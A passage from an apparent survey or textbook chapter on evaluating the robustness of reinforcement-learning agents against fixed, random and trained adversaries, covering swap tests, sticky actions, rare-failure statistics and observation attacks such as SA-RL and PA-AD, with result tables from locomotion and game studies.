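A goal-reaching agent can cancel a script in the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' maze scripts turns every movement command by 90 degrees. On an open floor where commands move the agent directly, an agent that always steers straight for the goal would move sideways under this script and get no closer. An agent trained with the script would turn each command 90 degrees the other way and go straight to the goal. With the script switched off, the same correction would send the trained agent sideways, and it would get no closer.

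Testing agents only against a fixed adversary can rank them in the opposite order from a match between them. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares an agent trained only against a fixed baseline player with one trained partly by self-play, or against versions of itself. Over 20 matches, the baseline-trained agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, a much wider margin than the self-play agent's. When the two agents played each other, the baseline-trained agent lost by 14.3 to 0.7.

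Scripted opponents in team combat give similar results. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that two standard methods won nearly every battle against the usual enemy script, but their win rates fell sharply when the script changed. Training against several scripts only partly fixed this. The teams won about 60% of battles under conditions they had trained on and about 20% under new ones.

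A fixed opponent can be so predictable that agents hardly need to observe it. *SMACv2* (2022) tested "open-loop" policies, which act without seeing how the battle unfolds, and found only four StarCraft maps on which they couldn't learn to play well at all.

### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested for this kind of familiarity in simulated locomotion tasks with the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The adversary received the same observations as the agent and could add up to 0.25 in either direction to each of the agent's motor commands, which themselves could reach 1 in either direction. The two trained alongside each other, and the adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's.

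Retraining the same pair from a different random seed produces a different adversary. The swap experiment tested each agent against its own adversary and against adversaries from other seeds. The swapped adversaries were therefore learned, fixed and held out, and had the same channel and budget as the agent's own adversary.

Agents trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but very low rewards against adversaries from any other seed. A training log would show only the high rewards. Agents trained against three adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, did well against adversaries from every seed.

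The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first, because rewards against a few adversaries give only an upper bound on worst-case performance. Each reward for the three-adversary agents is also an average over all three adversaries from a seed, which could hide serious damage by one of them. The three adversaries also shared the training data that a single adversary would have had to itself, so they may have been weaker, a possibility that Vinitsky and colleagues raise. The paper shows the swap rewards only as a heat map, with 20 trials per square, and doesn't name the task, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with other results.

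### Tests with altered mass and friction

Vinitsky and colleagues checked whether the three-adversary agents were more robust by testing them on changes that the adversaries had not been able to make. In their validation set, which they also used to choose training settings, they scaled the mass of the torso and the friction of every surface. For Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times normal. For Half-Cheetah and Ant, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal and friction from 0.1 to 0.9.

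The held-out set had eight tests for each body and changed only friction. Each test gave some parts the highest friction from the validation range and the rest the lowest. In one Hopper test, the torso and lower leg had a friction of 1.3, while the floor, thigh and foot had a friction of 0.7.

The table gives average rewards over ten training seeds, with 20 episodes for each seed and test. The agents in the last column trained with random mass and friction drawn from the validation ranges, so they had already encountered conditions like those in the validation set.

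| Body and test set | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
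| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Three adversaries beat one in every row of the table, but the gain depended heavily on the body. On the held-out tests, it was 75% for Hopper, 7% for Half-Cheetah and 2% for Ant. Adding a single adversary made little difference on the validation sets but nearly doubled Hopper's held-out reward. When the researchers tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, held-out reward rose until there were three and then tended to fall.

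The appendix shows that the three-adversary agents, which averaged 1,598 on Hopper's eight held-out tests, earned between 2,080 and 2,240 on five of them and about 600 on the other three. The agents trained with random mass and friction had a nearly identical average but earned between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, so the case that they are robust is much stronger than the averages suggest.

Training on the test conditions didn't always raise the score. On Half-Cheetah, agents trained on the validation ranges did far worse on them than agents trained with no interference, because they had learned to do well at low friction and did badly elsewhere. With a friction range of 0.5 to 1.5, the same method produced the most robust agents. Similarly, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) reports that agents trained only against a fixed test opponent in the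 card game did worse against it than agents trained by self-play. An agent's score on a test it trained on is therefore harder to interpret, but not necessarily too high.

### What later work found

Researchers still use versions of the swap test. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) pairs every seed of one training method with every seed of another, which gives 100 pairings per comparison in a laser-tag game and 25 in a car race. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) runs every wind-farm controller against every trained adversary. An expert-designed controller did well with accurate sensors and against one adversary, but against four others the farm produced hardly more power than it would have without any steering of the turbines.

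However, an agent can survive every swap and still lose to an adversary trained against it. Czempin and Gleave, who draw this contrast with Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment, trained laser-tag agents against as many as 80 opponents, froze the agents and then trained new adversaries against them. An adversary needed almost twice as much training to beat an agent from the 80-opponent group as to beat one trained by self-play, but with enough training the new adversaries won on average. These were two-player games, which probably allow more kinds of attack than small changes to motor commands. Even so, Vinitsky and colleagues' swaps now look like evidence only that training with three adversaries protects an agent from adversaries made for other agents. *UACER* (2025), another locomotion study, accordingly trains a new adversary against each finished agent for its final test.

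### When a fixed adversary is enough

Fixed adversaries remain the best choice for some purposes, including comparing agents. If two agents face different trained adversaries, the gap between their scores may come from the adversaries. With a fixed adversary, the interference follows the same rule for both agents. Chen and colleagues also pair their test episodes, which reduces the role of luck in the comparison. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Pinto and colleagues' choice of mass and friction changes because using somebody else's test settings makes it harder to pick favourable ones.

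A comparison against fixed adversaries holds only for the disturbances tested. Chen and colleagues found that the rankings of training methods changed with the task and the disturbance, and that methods didn't reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports success rates for real robots on four manipulation tasks with set rules for disturbing the robot, such as moving a T-shaped block while the robot is pushing it. Without interference, two methods closed a bin in every attempt. When both faced the same disturbance rule, one succeeded 93% of the time and the other 47%. The rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 attempts. That is enough to take this gap seriously, but not the gaps of two or three attempts elsewhere in the results.

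Fixed tests also make failures easier to diagnose. An engineer who finds that Hopper falls at one combination of friction values can replay that combination, change the controller and rerun the same test. A learned adversary that has to be retrained after every change may find a different weakness each time, which makes it hard to tell whether the original fault is fixed.

A fixed adversary is enough on its own when the disturbance is known and doesn't adapt to the agent. If a robot arm will only ever carry one of five known loads, the tester can try all five, and the lowest measured success rate is the arm's worst-case success rate, apart from sampling error. Training on those loads also makes sense, because the arm will carry them in use. If the load can take any value in a range, testing a grid of values works nearly as well, provided performance doesn't drop sharply between grid points.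 The test should also include the case with no disturbance if that can occur in use.

Outside such cases, readers need to know whether any of the agents trained on the test adversary, or on a range that includes it. One of Lee and Lee's pole-balancing methods trained with random masses from ranges that covered the whole test grid. At the most difficult mass setting, it had the lowest cost of the six methods in their main comparison, 11.78 against 19.40 for ordinary training. Under the strongest push, it had the highest cost, 53.59 against 28.76, though Lee and Lee say that their push test doesn't measure the worst case. They also state the training ranges. Without that information, a reader who saw only the mass results would probably have taken this method for the most robust of the six.

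Agents can also be fitted to a test indirectly, when researchers choose training settings by their scores on it. This can happen across a whole field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) looked at 14 popular StarCraft maps and found that by 2021 the best published win rates on most of them were at or near 100%, so the methods may have been partly fitted to those maps. Testers should therefore say whether they used the adversary to choose settings, as well as whether the agents trained with it. They can also test the agents with the adversary switched off and, if it has a direction, reversed. An agent that has only learned to compensate for a fixed wind will do worse in both tests.

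## Random adversaries

A random adversary's interference follows no rule that an agent could learn to cancel, as it can with a fixed adversary. The usual version is the uniform random adversary, which at every step picks one of the moves its budget allows with equal probability. In CLEVR-Play, one of two goal-reaching tasks from Purves and colleagues, the adversary has nine moves: a push in any of eight compass directions, or no push.

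Purves and colleagues included a uniform random adversary in their tests because it maximises entropy, the standard measure of how hard the next move is to predict. With nine equally likely moves, the entropy is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and even a perfect forecaster guesses the next move correctly only one time in nine. Any other way of choosing moves would let the forecaster do better at least some of the time.

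They also warn that it may be too easy. Although each push is unpredictable, most of them cancel out, so the total effect of many pushes is predictable.

### Fresh noise and held disturbances

Suppose an adversary pushes an object 1 unit to the left or right at each of 100 steps, and nothing else moves it. If a coin toss decides each direction, the average displacement is zero. Each push has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent pushes add up to 100, so the typical (root-mean-square) net displacement is √100 = 10 units. The object ends at least 30 units to the right of its starting point in only about 1 episode in 570. An adversary that always pushes the same way moves the object 100 units.

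The gap is wider if the agent can move the object back towards its target by half a unit per step. The persistent opponent still drives the object about 50 units away in 100 steps. When coin tosses decide the pushes, the object stays within 2 units of the target about 89% of the time. A tester who tried only the coin tosses might conclude that the agent can handle pushes twice as strong as its own, which is true only if the pushes keep changing direction.

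If the adversary instead tosses the coin once, at the start, and pushes that way for the whole episode, the object moves 100 units every time, as far as the persistent opponent moves it. If the adversary tosses a new coin every ten steps, the typical displacement is about 32 units. All of these adversaries are random and have the same budget per step, so a report that gives only the size of the noise leaves out much of what determines the score.

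A random disturbance that is held constant still differs from an adversarial one because it is chosen without regard to the goal. A steady push to the left helps an agent whose goal is on the left. An agent that always succeeds when pushed toward its goal and always fails when pushed away from it would score about 50% overall, so testers should report success separately for the two cases.

Robotics researchers commonly use both kinds of disturbance in training. *HiLo* (2025), a study of humanoid walking, writes the disturbed motor torque as

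τ̃ₜ = τₜ + (1 − m)τₜ^RFI + m τ^RAO,

where τₜ is the intended torque, τₜ^RFI is a random torque that changes at every step, τ^RAO is a constant random offset, and m sets the balance between them. For a four-legged robot, *KiRAS* (2026) changes the body's mass and centre of mass at the start of an episode, then alters its velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second every five seconds.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, create a new random adversary for each training episode. The adversary is a small neural network with random weights that stay fixed throughout the episode, and it turns the robot's state into extra torques on its joints. A walking robot passes through similar states at every stride, so it gets similar torques each time, and these don't average out as fresh noise does. Cha and colleagues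 report that a 100-kilogram humanoid trained this way coped better with unfamiliar conditions than one trained with existing methods, both in simulation and on the real robot.

Noise that is redrawn at every step can still contain a constant offset. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of over 60 tasks for robustness tests, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 to the observations of the simulated Ant. This noise averages 0.5, so it amounts to a constant offset of 0.5 plus a random part of at most 0.3 in either direction. The Ant's reward fell further when a large language model chose the disturbances within the same range, using a description of the task and the current state and reward.

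Fresh noise can also be harmful. In another locomotion experiment by Gu and colleagues, the reward of ordinary agents on Half-Cheetah dropped quickly as the noise grew, especially when they had trained without it. The argument that noise cancels out applies when small errors add up over time and the agent can recover from each one, but not when a single bad push can make it fall, as on a narrow ledge.

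### Rare failures and clean records

Random testing is also poor at finding failures that require a particular sequence of events. Suppose an agent fails only if five particular pushes arrive in a row, and the adversary picks each push at random from nine options. One attempt produces the sequence with probability (1/9)⁵, or 1 in 59,049. If each episode allows one attempt, 1,000 episodes have a 1.7% chance of including the failure. A 95% chance would take about 177,000 episodes.

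The odds of finding the failure depend heavily on how many steps the sequence can start from. If it works from any of the 46 possible starting steps in a 50-step episode, a random adversary finds the failure within 1,000 episodes a little over half the time, while an adversary that knows the sequence needs only one episode. Each additional push the failure requires makes it nine times rarer under random pushes.

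*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested five agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Each episode started from a random pose and was scored only on whether the humanoid fell. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent was trained on. When the researchers instead chose starting poses with a predictor trained on the falls of earlier versions of the agent, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes.

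Rare failures also make agents hard to rank. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. In the random tests, 36 of them never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36, although some were much more reliable than others.

A test with no failures still gives a statistical upper bound on the agent's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the agent gets through 1,000 independent episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and lower for any larger p. So after 1,000 episodes with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. In general, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes.

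This bound applies only to the adversary in the test. The agent that fails after five particular pushes has a true failure rate of 0.0017% in the one-attempt version of the test, well within the bound. But its worst-case success rate is zero, because a best-response adversary would make those five pushes every time.

The bound also applies only to the mix of goals in the test. If the 1,000 episodes covered 100 goals with ten episodes each, each goal has only ten successes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The agent could have a serious weakness at one corner of the table that the overall figure would hardly reflect.

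### The same agents under noise and under trained adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same locomotion agents with no disturbance, with random noise added to their actions, and with adversaries trained against each finished, frozen agent. The scores are normalised returns, so they measure reward rather than goals reached.

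They compared four ways of training an agent: without an adversary, against one adversary as in Pinto and colleagues' work, against a population of adversaries as in Vinitsky and colleagues' work, and against a "herd". A herd has ten adversaries, and the agent trains only against the three that currently do it the most damage.

| Body and disturbance | No adversary | One | Population | Herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
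| Hopper, none | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, random noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, trained adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, none | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, random noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Half-Cheetah, trained adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, none | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, random noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
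| Walker2d, trained adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The methods rank in the same order under all three conditions on Hopper, but their order changes on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. On Half-Cheetah, training against one adversary scored lowest without disturbances, tied for highest under random noise, and ranked third under trained adversaries.

Most of these changes in ranking are weak evidence, because results varied a lot between training runs. The population's 0.24 on Half-Cheetah has a spread of 0.36 either way, so its lead over the 0.19 for a single adversary means little. The change in the size of the gaps is more informative. On Walker2d, the herd-trained agents beat the agents trained without an adversary by 0.05 under random noise and by 0.32 under trained adversaries. A tester with only the noise results would reasonably have concluded that the extra training wasn't worthwhile.

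Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, a different learning algorithm, and found an even sharper contrast on Walker2d. The agents trained without an adversary scored 0.94 with no disturbance, 0.93 under random noise and 0.30 under trained adversaries.

The noise altered the agent's actions, while the trained adversaries applied forces to its body, so these gaps don't come only from the difference between random and purposeful interference. The difference in what was disturbed probably explains why, in the PPO experiments on Hopper, agents trained against a population scored lower under random noise (0.53) than under the supposedly worst adversary (0.68). If the adversary had been able to produce the same noise, a true best response would have lowered the score at least as far as the noise did.

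An agent that does well against trained adversaries may therefore still do badly against noise. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a similar case, in which small uniform noise in the observations of one adversarially trained driving agent occasionally changed its actions by more than 0.2, while another agent's actions never changed by more than 0.15. These figures measure the change in the action, not whether the car completed its route, and according to the paper such changes would be more likely to cause an uncomfortable ride than a crash. Random tests are worth including because they take so little compute.

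### Sticky actions

The best-established random test has the narrower purpose of catching agents that have memorised what to do. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed it in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) for a popular set of Atari video games. The games contain no randomness, so an agent can get a high score by replaying a successful sequence of actions without looking at the screen.

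With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the last action it carried out instead of the agent's new choice. If the agent chooses a at step t, the game carries out

- a with probability 1 − ς,
- the previously executed action with probability ς.

Machado and colleagues set ς, the probability that the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one, to 0.25. This probability does not depend on the state of the game, although the repeated action depends on what the agent did before.

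For an agent that watches the screen, this effectively delays new actions by an irregular amount, a third of a frame on average. Agents usually choose an action once every four or five frames, and with four frames per choice, only one choice in 256 never takes effect. The agent can also choose a different action before a delayed one takes effect. Replacing actions with random ones would be harsher. In the game Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a random action could make a careful agent jump off the edge.

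To check that the test works, Machado and colleagues ran the Brute, an algorithm that records the action sequences it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. On the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 points without sticky actions and 308 with them. DQN, a standard deep learning agent that responds to the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123. The random repetitions moved the Brute from first to last among the agents tested on that game. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed features of the screen, lost nearly a fifth of its score on two of the five games, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that respond to the screen.

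These game scores come from the last 100 episodes of training, and the agents trained with sticky actions. The scores show which algorithms can learn despite the repeated actions, but they don't measure how well a trained agent performs when it first encounters them.

Randomness that acts only at the start of an episode is less effective at exposing memorised action sequences. Machado and colleagues note that the Brute still does well if the game begins with a random number of idle steps, because everything after that is predictable again. Noise at every step is better because it can disrupt a memorised sequence at any point. The same problem could arise with a goal-reaching agent that always starts in the same place and faces only a few goals, since it might memorise one route to each goal. Sticky actions would be an easy way to test for this.

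### When the disturbance is not hostile

A test against the worst possible adversary can understate the robustness of an agent that will face wind or sensor noise. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, compare random and worst-case treatments of the same disturbances. They estimate V(x), a measure close to a success rate. It is the probability that a given policy, starting from state x, reaches a target region before it enters a forbidden one.

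V is 1 inside the target and 0 inside the forbidden region. Everywhere else, it equals the average of V over the states that could come next. Fontanari and colleagues run the policy many times under random disturbances and train a neural network to estimate V from the results. For each recorded step, training moves the estimate for the current state towards the estimate for the next one, so information about successes and failures gradually spreads back to earlier states. The method needs a simulator, but not the physical equations or the formula for the noise.

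Their simplest example is a single number x that changes at each step according to

x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + w).

The controller picks u between −1 and 1. The disturbance w is bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1, cut off at −4 and 4. The target is the region from −2 to −1, and everything at or below −2 is forbidden.

Suppose x starts above −1 and the controller pushes down as hard as it can, with u = −1. If w is always 4, the equation becomes x′ = 1.01x + 0.03, and x moves up at every step. So in the worst case, the controller never reaches the target from any starting point above it. With random w, the pushes largely cancel out, and the same controller reaches the target more than 99% of the time from anywhere between −1 and 0.8. A worst-case test would give this controller a score of zero for all of those starting points, even though the worst case practically never happens if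 w is random.

Fontanari and colleagues then compared their method with a learned worst-case method, LCRL, on two larger simulated systems. In one, a drone must overtake a rival and pass through a gate first, without entering the rival's airflow. In the other, Hopper must travel past a 50-metre mark without falling. Both tasks have a single fixed goal and a yes-or-no result. For each system, they sampled 1,000 states and ran the policy 4,000 times from each under random disturbances. They counted a state as good if the policy succeeded in at least 99% of those runs.

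On Hopper, the random treatment raised almost no false alarms (good states labelled as bad), markedly fewer than LCRL. LCRL's median rate of missed failures was also about 4% higher. In the drone race, LCRL again missed more failures at its standard setting. A stricter setting reduced its missed failures but raised its false alarm rate above 6%.

One would expect false alarms from a pessimistic method, but not missed failures. A policy that succeeds from a given state against every allowed disturbance must also succeed there against random ones, so a correct worst-case method would never miss a failure. LCRL's misses must therefore come from errors in what it learned, and Fontanari and colleagues suggest that it never found the worst disturbances on Hopper. The comparison also favours their own method, because they judged both methods by success under random noise, which only theirs is designed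 to predict. The one-number example is therefore the clearer evidence that worst-case scores can be too pessimistic.

Fontanari and colleagues also used V as a safety switch for Hopper. A fast controller runs until its predicted chance of success drops below 99%, and then a more cautious one takes over. With disturbances of up to 0.15 metres per second, the switch raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%. With disturbances of up to 0.20 metres per second, more than the network had trained on, it raised the rate from 83.1% to 91.0%. The researchers attribute the shortfall from 99% to the fast controller visiting states that were rare in the training data.

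The accuracy of such a probability depends on how well the assumed noise matches the adversary's behavior. In the drone race, the rival flies straight for the gate, and random noise represents uncertainty about its acceleration. This is reasonable if the rival ignores the other drone. If it tries to block the other drone, its movements will depend on where that drone is going, and the worst-case treatment is more relevant.

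## Adversaries trained against the agent

A random adversary finds a rare weakness only by luck. A learned adversary can use the results of one episode to choose better moves in the next, and once it finds a weakness, it can exploit that weakness every time. Training an adversary against the finished agent is therefore the most direct way to look for a best response. But the training can fail to find one, which makes the agent look more robust than it is.

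### Treating the frozen agent as part of the environment

Since a frozen agent's reactions are part of the adversary's environment, a tester can combine them with the physics in one formula. Let π(a | s, g) be the probability that the agent picks action a in state s with goal g. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent picks a and the adversary picks b. For the adversary, the probability that its move b leads to s′ is then

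P̂(s′ | s, g, b) = Σₐ π(a | s, g) P(s′ | s, a, b).

The adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the agent's, so the policy that maximizes the adversary's total reward also minimizes the agent's. This policy is a best response to the agent.

Gleave and colleagues use this construction for an opponent with a body. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, apply it to false observations, where b is a false reading and the agent picks its action from b instead of s. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, describe the same problem for altered actions. The training loop is much the same for every channel:

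1. Freeze the agent and create an untrained network for the adversary, which takes the state and the goal as input.
2. At each time step, let the adversary propose a change, and cut the change back if it exceeds the budget.
3. Let the agent act, and record the negative of its reward as the adversary's reward.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the adversary with a standard algorithm, so that moves followed by unusually high reward become more likely.
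5. Repeat until the agent's score stops falling, then run the adversary on fresh episodes and report that score.

In a task small enough to list every state, a tester can compute the best response exactly. For false observations, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) shows that the agent's value in each state under the best response satisfies

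V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where B(s) is the set of false readings that the budget allows in state s, the second sum runs over the possible next states, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the correct values.

Zhang and colleagues solved a problem of this kind on a small grid, where an agent has to reach a target and avoid traps while the adversary shifts the agent's reported position by one cell. With true readings, the agent easily reached the target. Under the best response, it never reached the target and repeatedly ran into a trap. The agent didn't use a neural network, so the failure came from the policy itself, not a network's errors. A second policy, which remembered earlier readings, got close to a perfect reward under the same adversary. But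 they had computed that policy for this one adversary, so the result has the same weakness as any score against a familiar fixed adversary.

In larger tasks, the adversary is a neural network and its training only approximates the best response. How good the approximation is also depends on whether the adversary's reward matches the score the tester reports. If the adversary receives −1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discount, its expected return is exactly minus the success rate. With a discount, a late success lowers the adversary's return less than an early one. Suppose the discount is 1% per step, the agent normally arrives at step 10, and each episode is limited to 50 steps. An adversary that delays every arrival to step 50 has an expected return of −0.99⁵⁰, or −0.61. One that prevents 30% of arrivals without slowing the rest has an expected return of −0.7 ×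 0.99¹⁰, or −0.63. Training would favour the first adversary, which leaves the success rate at 100%, over the second, which lowers it to 70%.

The adversary's observations also limit which attacks it can learn. If it can't observe the goal, at best it can learn the strongest attack that doesn't depend on the goal. An agent with memory may respond differently to the same state at different times, so the adversary needs access to that memory or a memory of its own.

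### Training the agent and the adversary together

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in their locomotion study, uses an adversary to train the agent. Both start untrained. The agent learns for some number of updates while the adversary's network stays fixed, and then the adversary learns while the agent's network stays fixed. Pinto and colleagues ran 500 rounds of training in most of their tasks.

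Researchers choose which body parts the adversary pushes on each simulated robot: the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, and the torso and both feet of Half-Cheetah. This lets them target known weak points and give the adversary abilities that the agent's own motors lack. The resulting pushes made physical sense. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the adversary tilted the pole further when it was already leaning and the cart was stationary. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push in the opposite direction would have disrupted the agent less, because it could have slowed the cart.

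Pinto and colleagues argue that random and fixed adversaries are both inadequate for training. The space of possible disturbances is too large to sample, so random ones would seldom include the hardest cases, and an agent that trains with a fixed adversary can overfit to it. They present the learned adversary as a practical way to improve the agent's CVaR, its average score over the worst x% of conditions. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller x and harsher conditions, but only loosely, since a limit on the adversary's force doesn't translate into any particular x.

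In joint training, each of the adversary's turns is a short version of the training loop above. The resulting adversary usually isn't a best response to the current agent, because it has trained mostly against earlier versions and gets only a limited number of updates before the agent changes again.

In one test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished agent and trained a new adversary against it. Across 50 training runs per task, the adversarially trained agents earned more reward than ordinary agents against these new adversaries. Pinto and colleagues attribute this to the agents' earlier training against similar adversaries. The test was fair in that no agent had met its test adversary, but the adversarially trained agents had long practice against that kind of interference. The result shows that practice with learned pushes helps against new learned pushes, but it is much weaker evidence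 about false observations or a blocked path.

This result is compatible with Vinitsky and colleagues' swap experiment, in which agents trained with a single adversary did very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Pinto and colleagues compared their agents with agents that had no adversarial training, while Vinitsky and colleagues compared the reward each agent earned against its own adversary with the reward it earned against unfamiliar ones. An agent can do better than one trained without an adversary and still earn much less against unfamiliar adversaries than it did against its own.

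### Three learned attacks on observations

Much of the work on false observations relies on the Robust SARSA, SA-RL and PA-AD attacks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* still used all three in 2026. It trained each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary for 2 million steps and used many adversaries per agent, since any one of them may train badly.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* introduced Robust SARSA, an attack that trains its own value network because the agent's may be inaccurate. The attack runs the frozen agent and learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that follows action a in state s. A training penalty keeps Q from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, because sharp changes give the attack misleading directions. During the test, the attack adjusts the false reading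 ŝ step by step to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), the estimated value in the true state s of the action the agent takes on seeing ŝ. This requires the weights of the agent's policy network.

The attack also doesn't plan over several steps. Q is calculated as if the agent will see true readings from the next step on, so the attack looks for the most harmful single action and may miss a series of mild errors that together lead the agent into a trap.

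SA-RL, from Zhang and colleagues, can plan such a series. It uses the loop described above to train a network that outputs the false reading directly. This requires running the agent and recording its rewards, but not access to its weights or gradients. The learning problem is harder, though, because the adversary has to choose as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant and thousands for a camera image.

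*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which shrinks the problem by splitting it in two. A learned "director" decides how the agent's action should change. An "actor", a calculation that needs no training, then searches for the allowed false reading that moves the agent's action furthest in that direction. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions instead of setting every pixel on the screen. Like Robust SARSA, PA-AD requires the weights of the policy network. Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces a best response, but training still has to find that director.

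The table compares the attacks on ordinary locomotion agents by average reward over 50 episodes. Every attack on a given body had the same budget.

| Body | No attack | Random noise | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| Half-Cheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

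Ant kept 93% of its reward under random noise. Robust SARSA made it nearly stop, and the two planning attacks gave it a negative reward, which in these tasks usually means moving backwards. PA-AD reduced reward the most on three bodies and SA-RL on the fourth, so testing with only one of them would have overstated at least one agent's robustness.

Agents with defences lost even more when the attack improved. An Ant agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained in alternation with SA-RL adversaries earned 3,765 under SA-RL, but only 220 under PA-AD with the same budget. Sun and colleagues then trained their own agents in alternation with PA-AD. Their Ant agent earned 2,986 under PA-AD, far more than the 220 earned by the earlier agent. Their Hopper agent earned 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, although PA-AD had been the stronger attack on the ordinary Hopper. Training against PA-AD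 had apparently made it a poor test of that agent. The effect appeared on only one of the four bodies, but it is a good reason to test a defended agent with at least one attack that its training did not use.

Nie and colleagues note that training a separate adversary takes extra samples, which may be difficult or impossible to collect. For altered actions, they instead use a value network that estimates the agent's value assuming the worst allowed change to every future action. In theory, these estimates converge to the agent's value under the adversary's best response. They use the network to make agents more robust, but it would be less reliable as a test score because its estimates can be too high or too low. By contrast, a success rate measured against an actual adversary is an upper bound on worst-case success, apart from sampling error.

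### Opponents with bodies

In Gleave and colleagues' running game, a blocker trained against the runner stopped it in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. The trained blocker won mainly by changing what the runner saw. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the runner, and received only a win-or-lose reward at the end of each game. Training took about 8 hours on four processor cores.

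The trained blocker never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact. The blocker had found particular positions that disrupted this runner's network. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the falls, because a motionless opponent was also unlike anything in the runner's training, and it won less than 1% of games, just as the randomly moving one did.

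The same method was less successful in sumo, where a player who falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three wrestlers fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponent won. Training had therefore not found a best response to those two wrestlers, since a best response must do at least as well as any opponent the rules allow, including an ordinary one.

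*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) isolates the effect of what the agent sees. A simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moves about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The researchers first trained the robots alongside a human who moved at random. They then fixed the robots' policies and trained the human to lower the robots' rewards. In one episode, the human loitered near a corner and the robot stopped moving.

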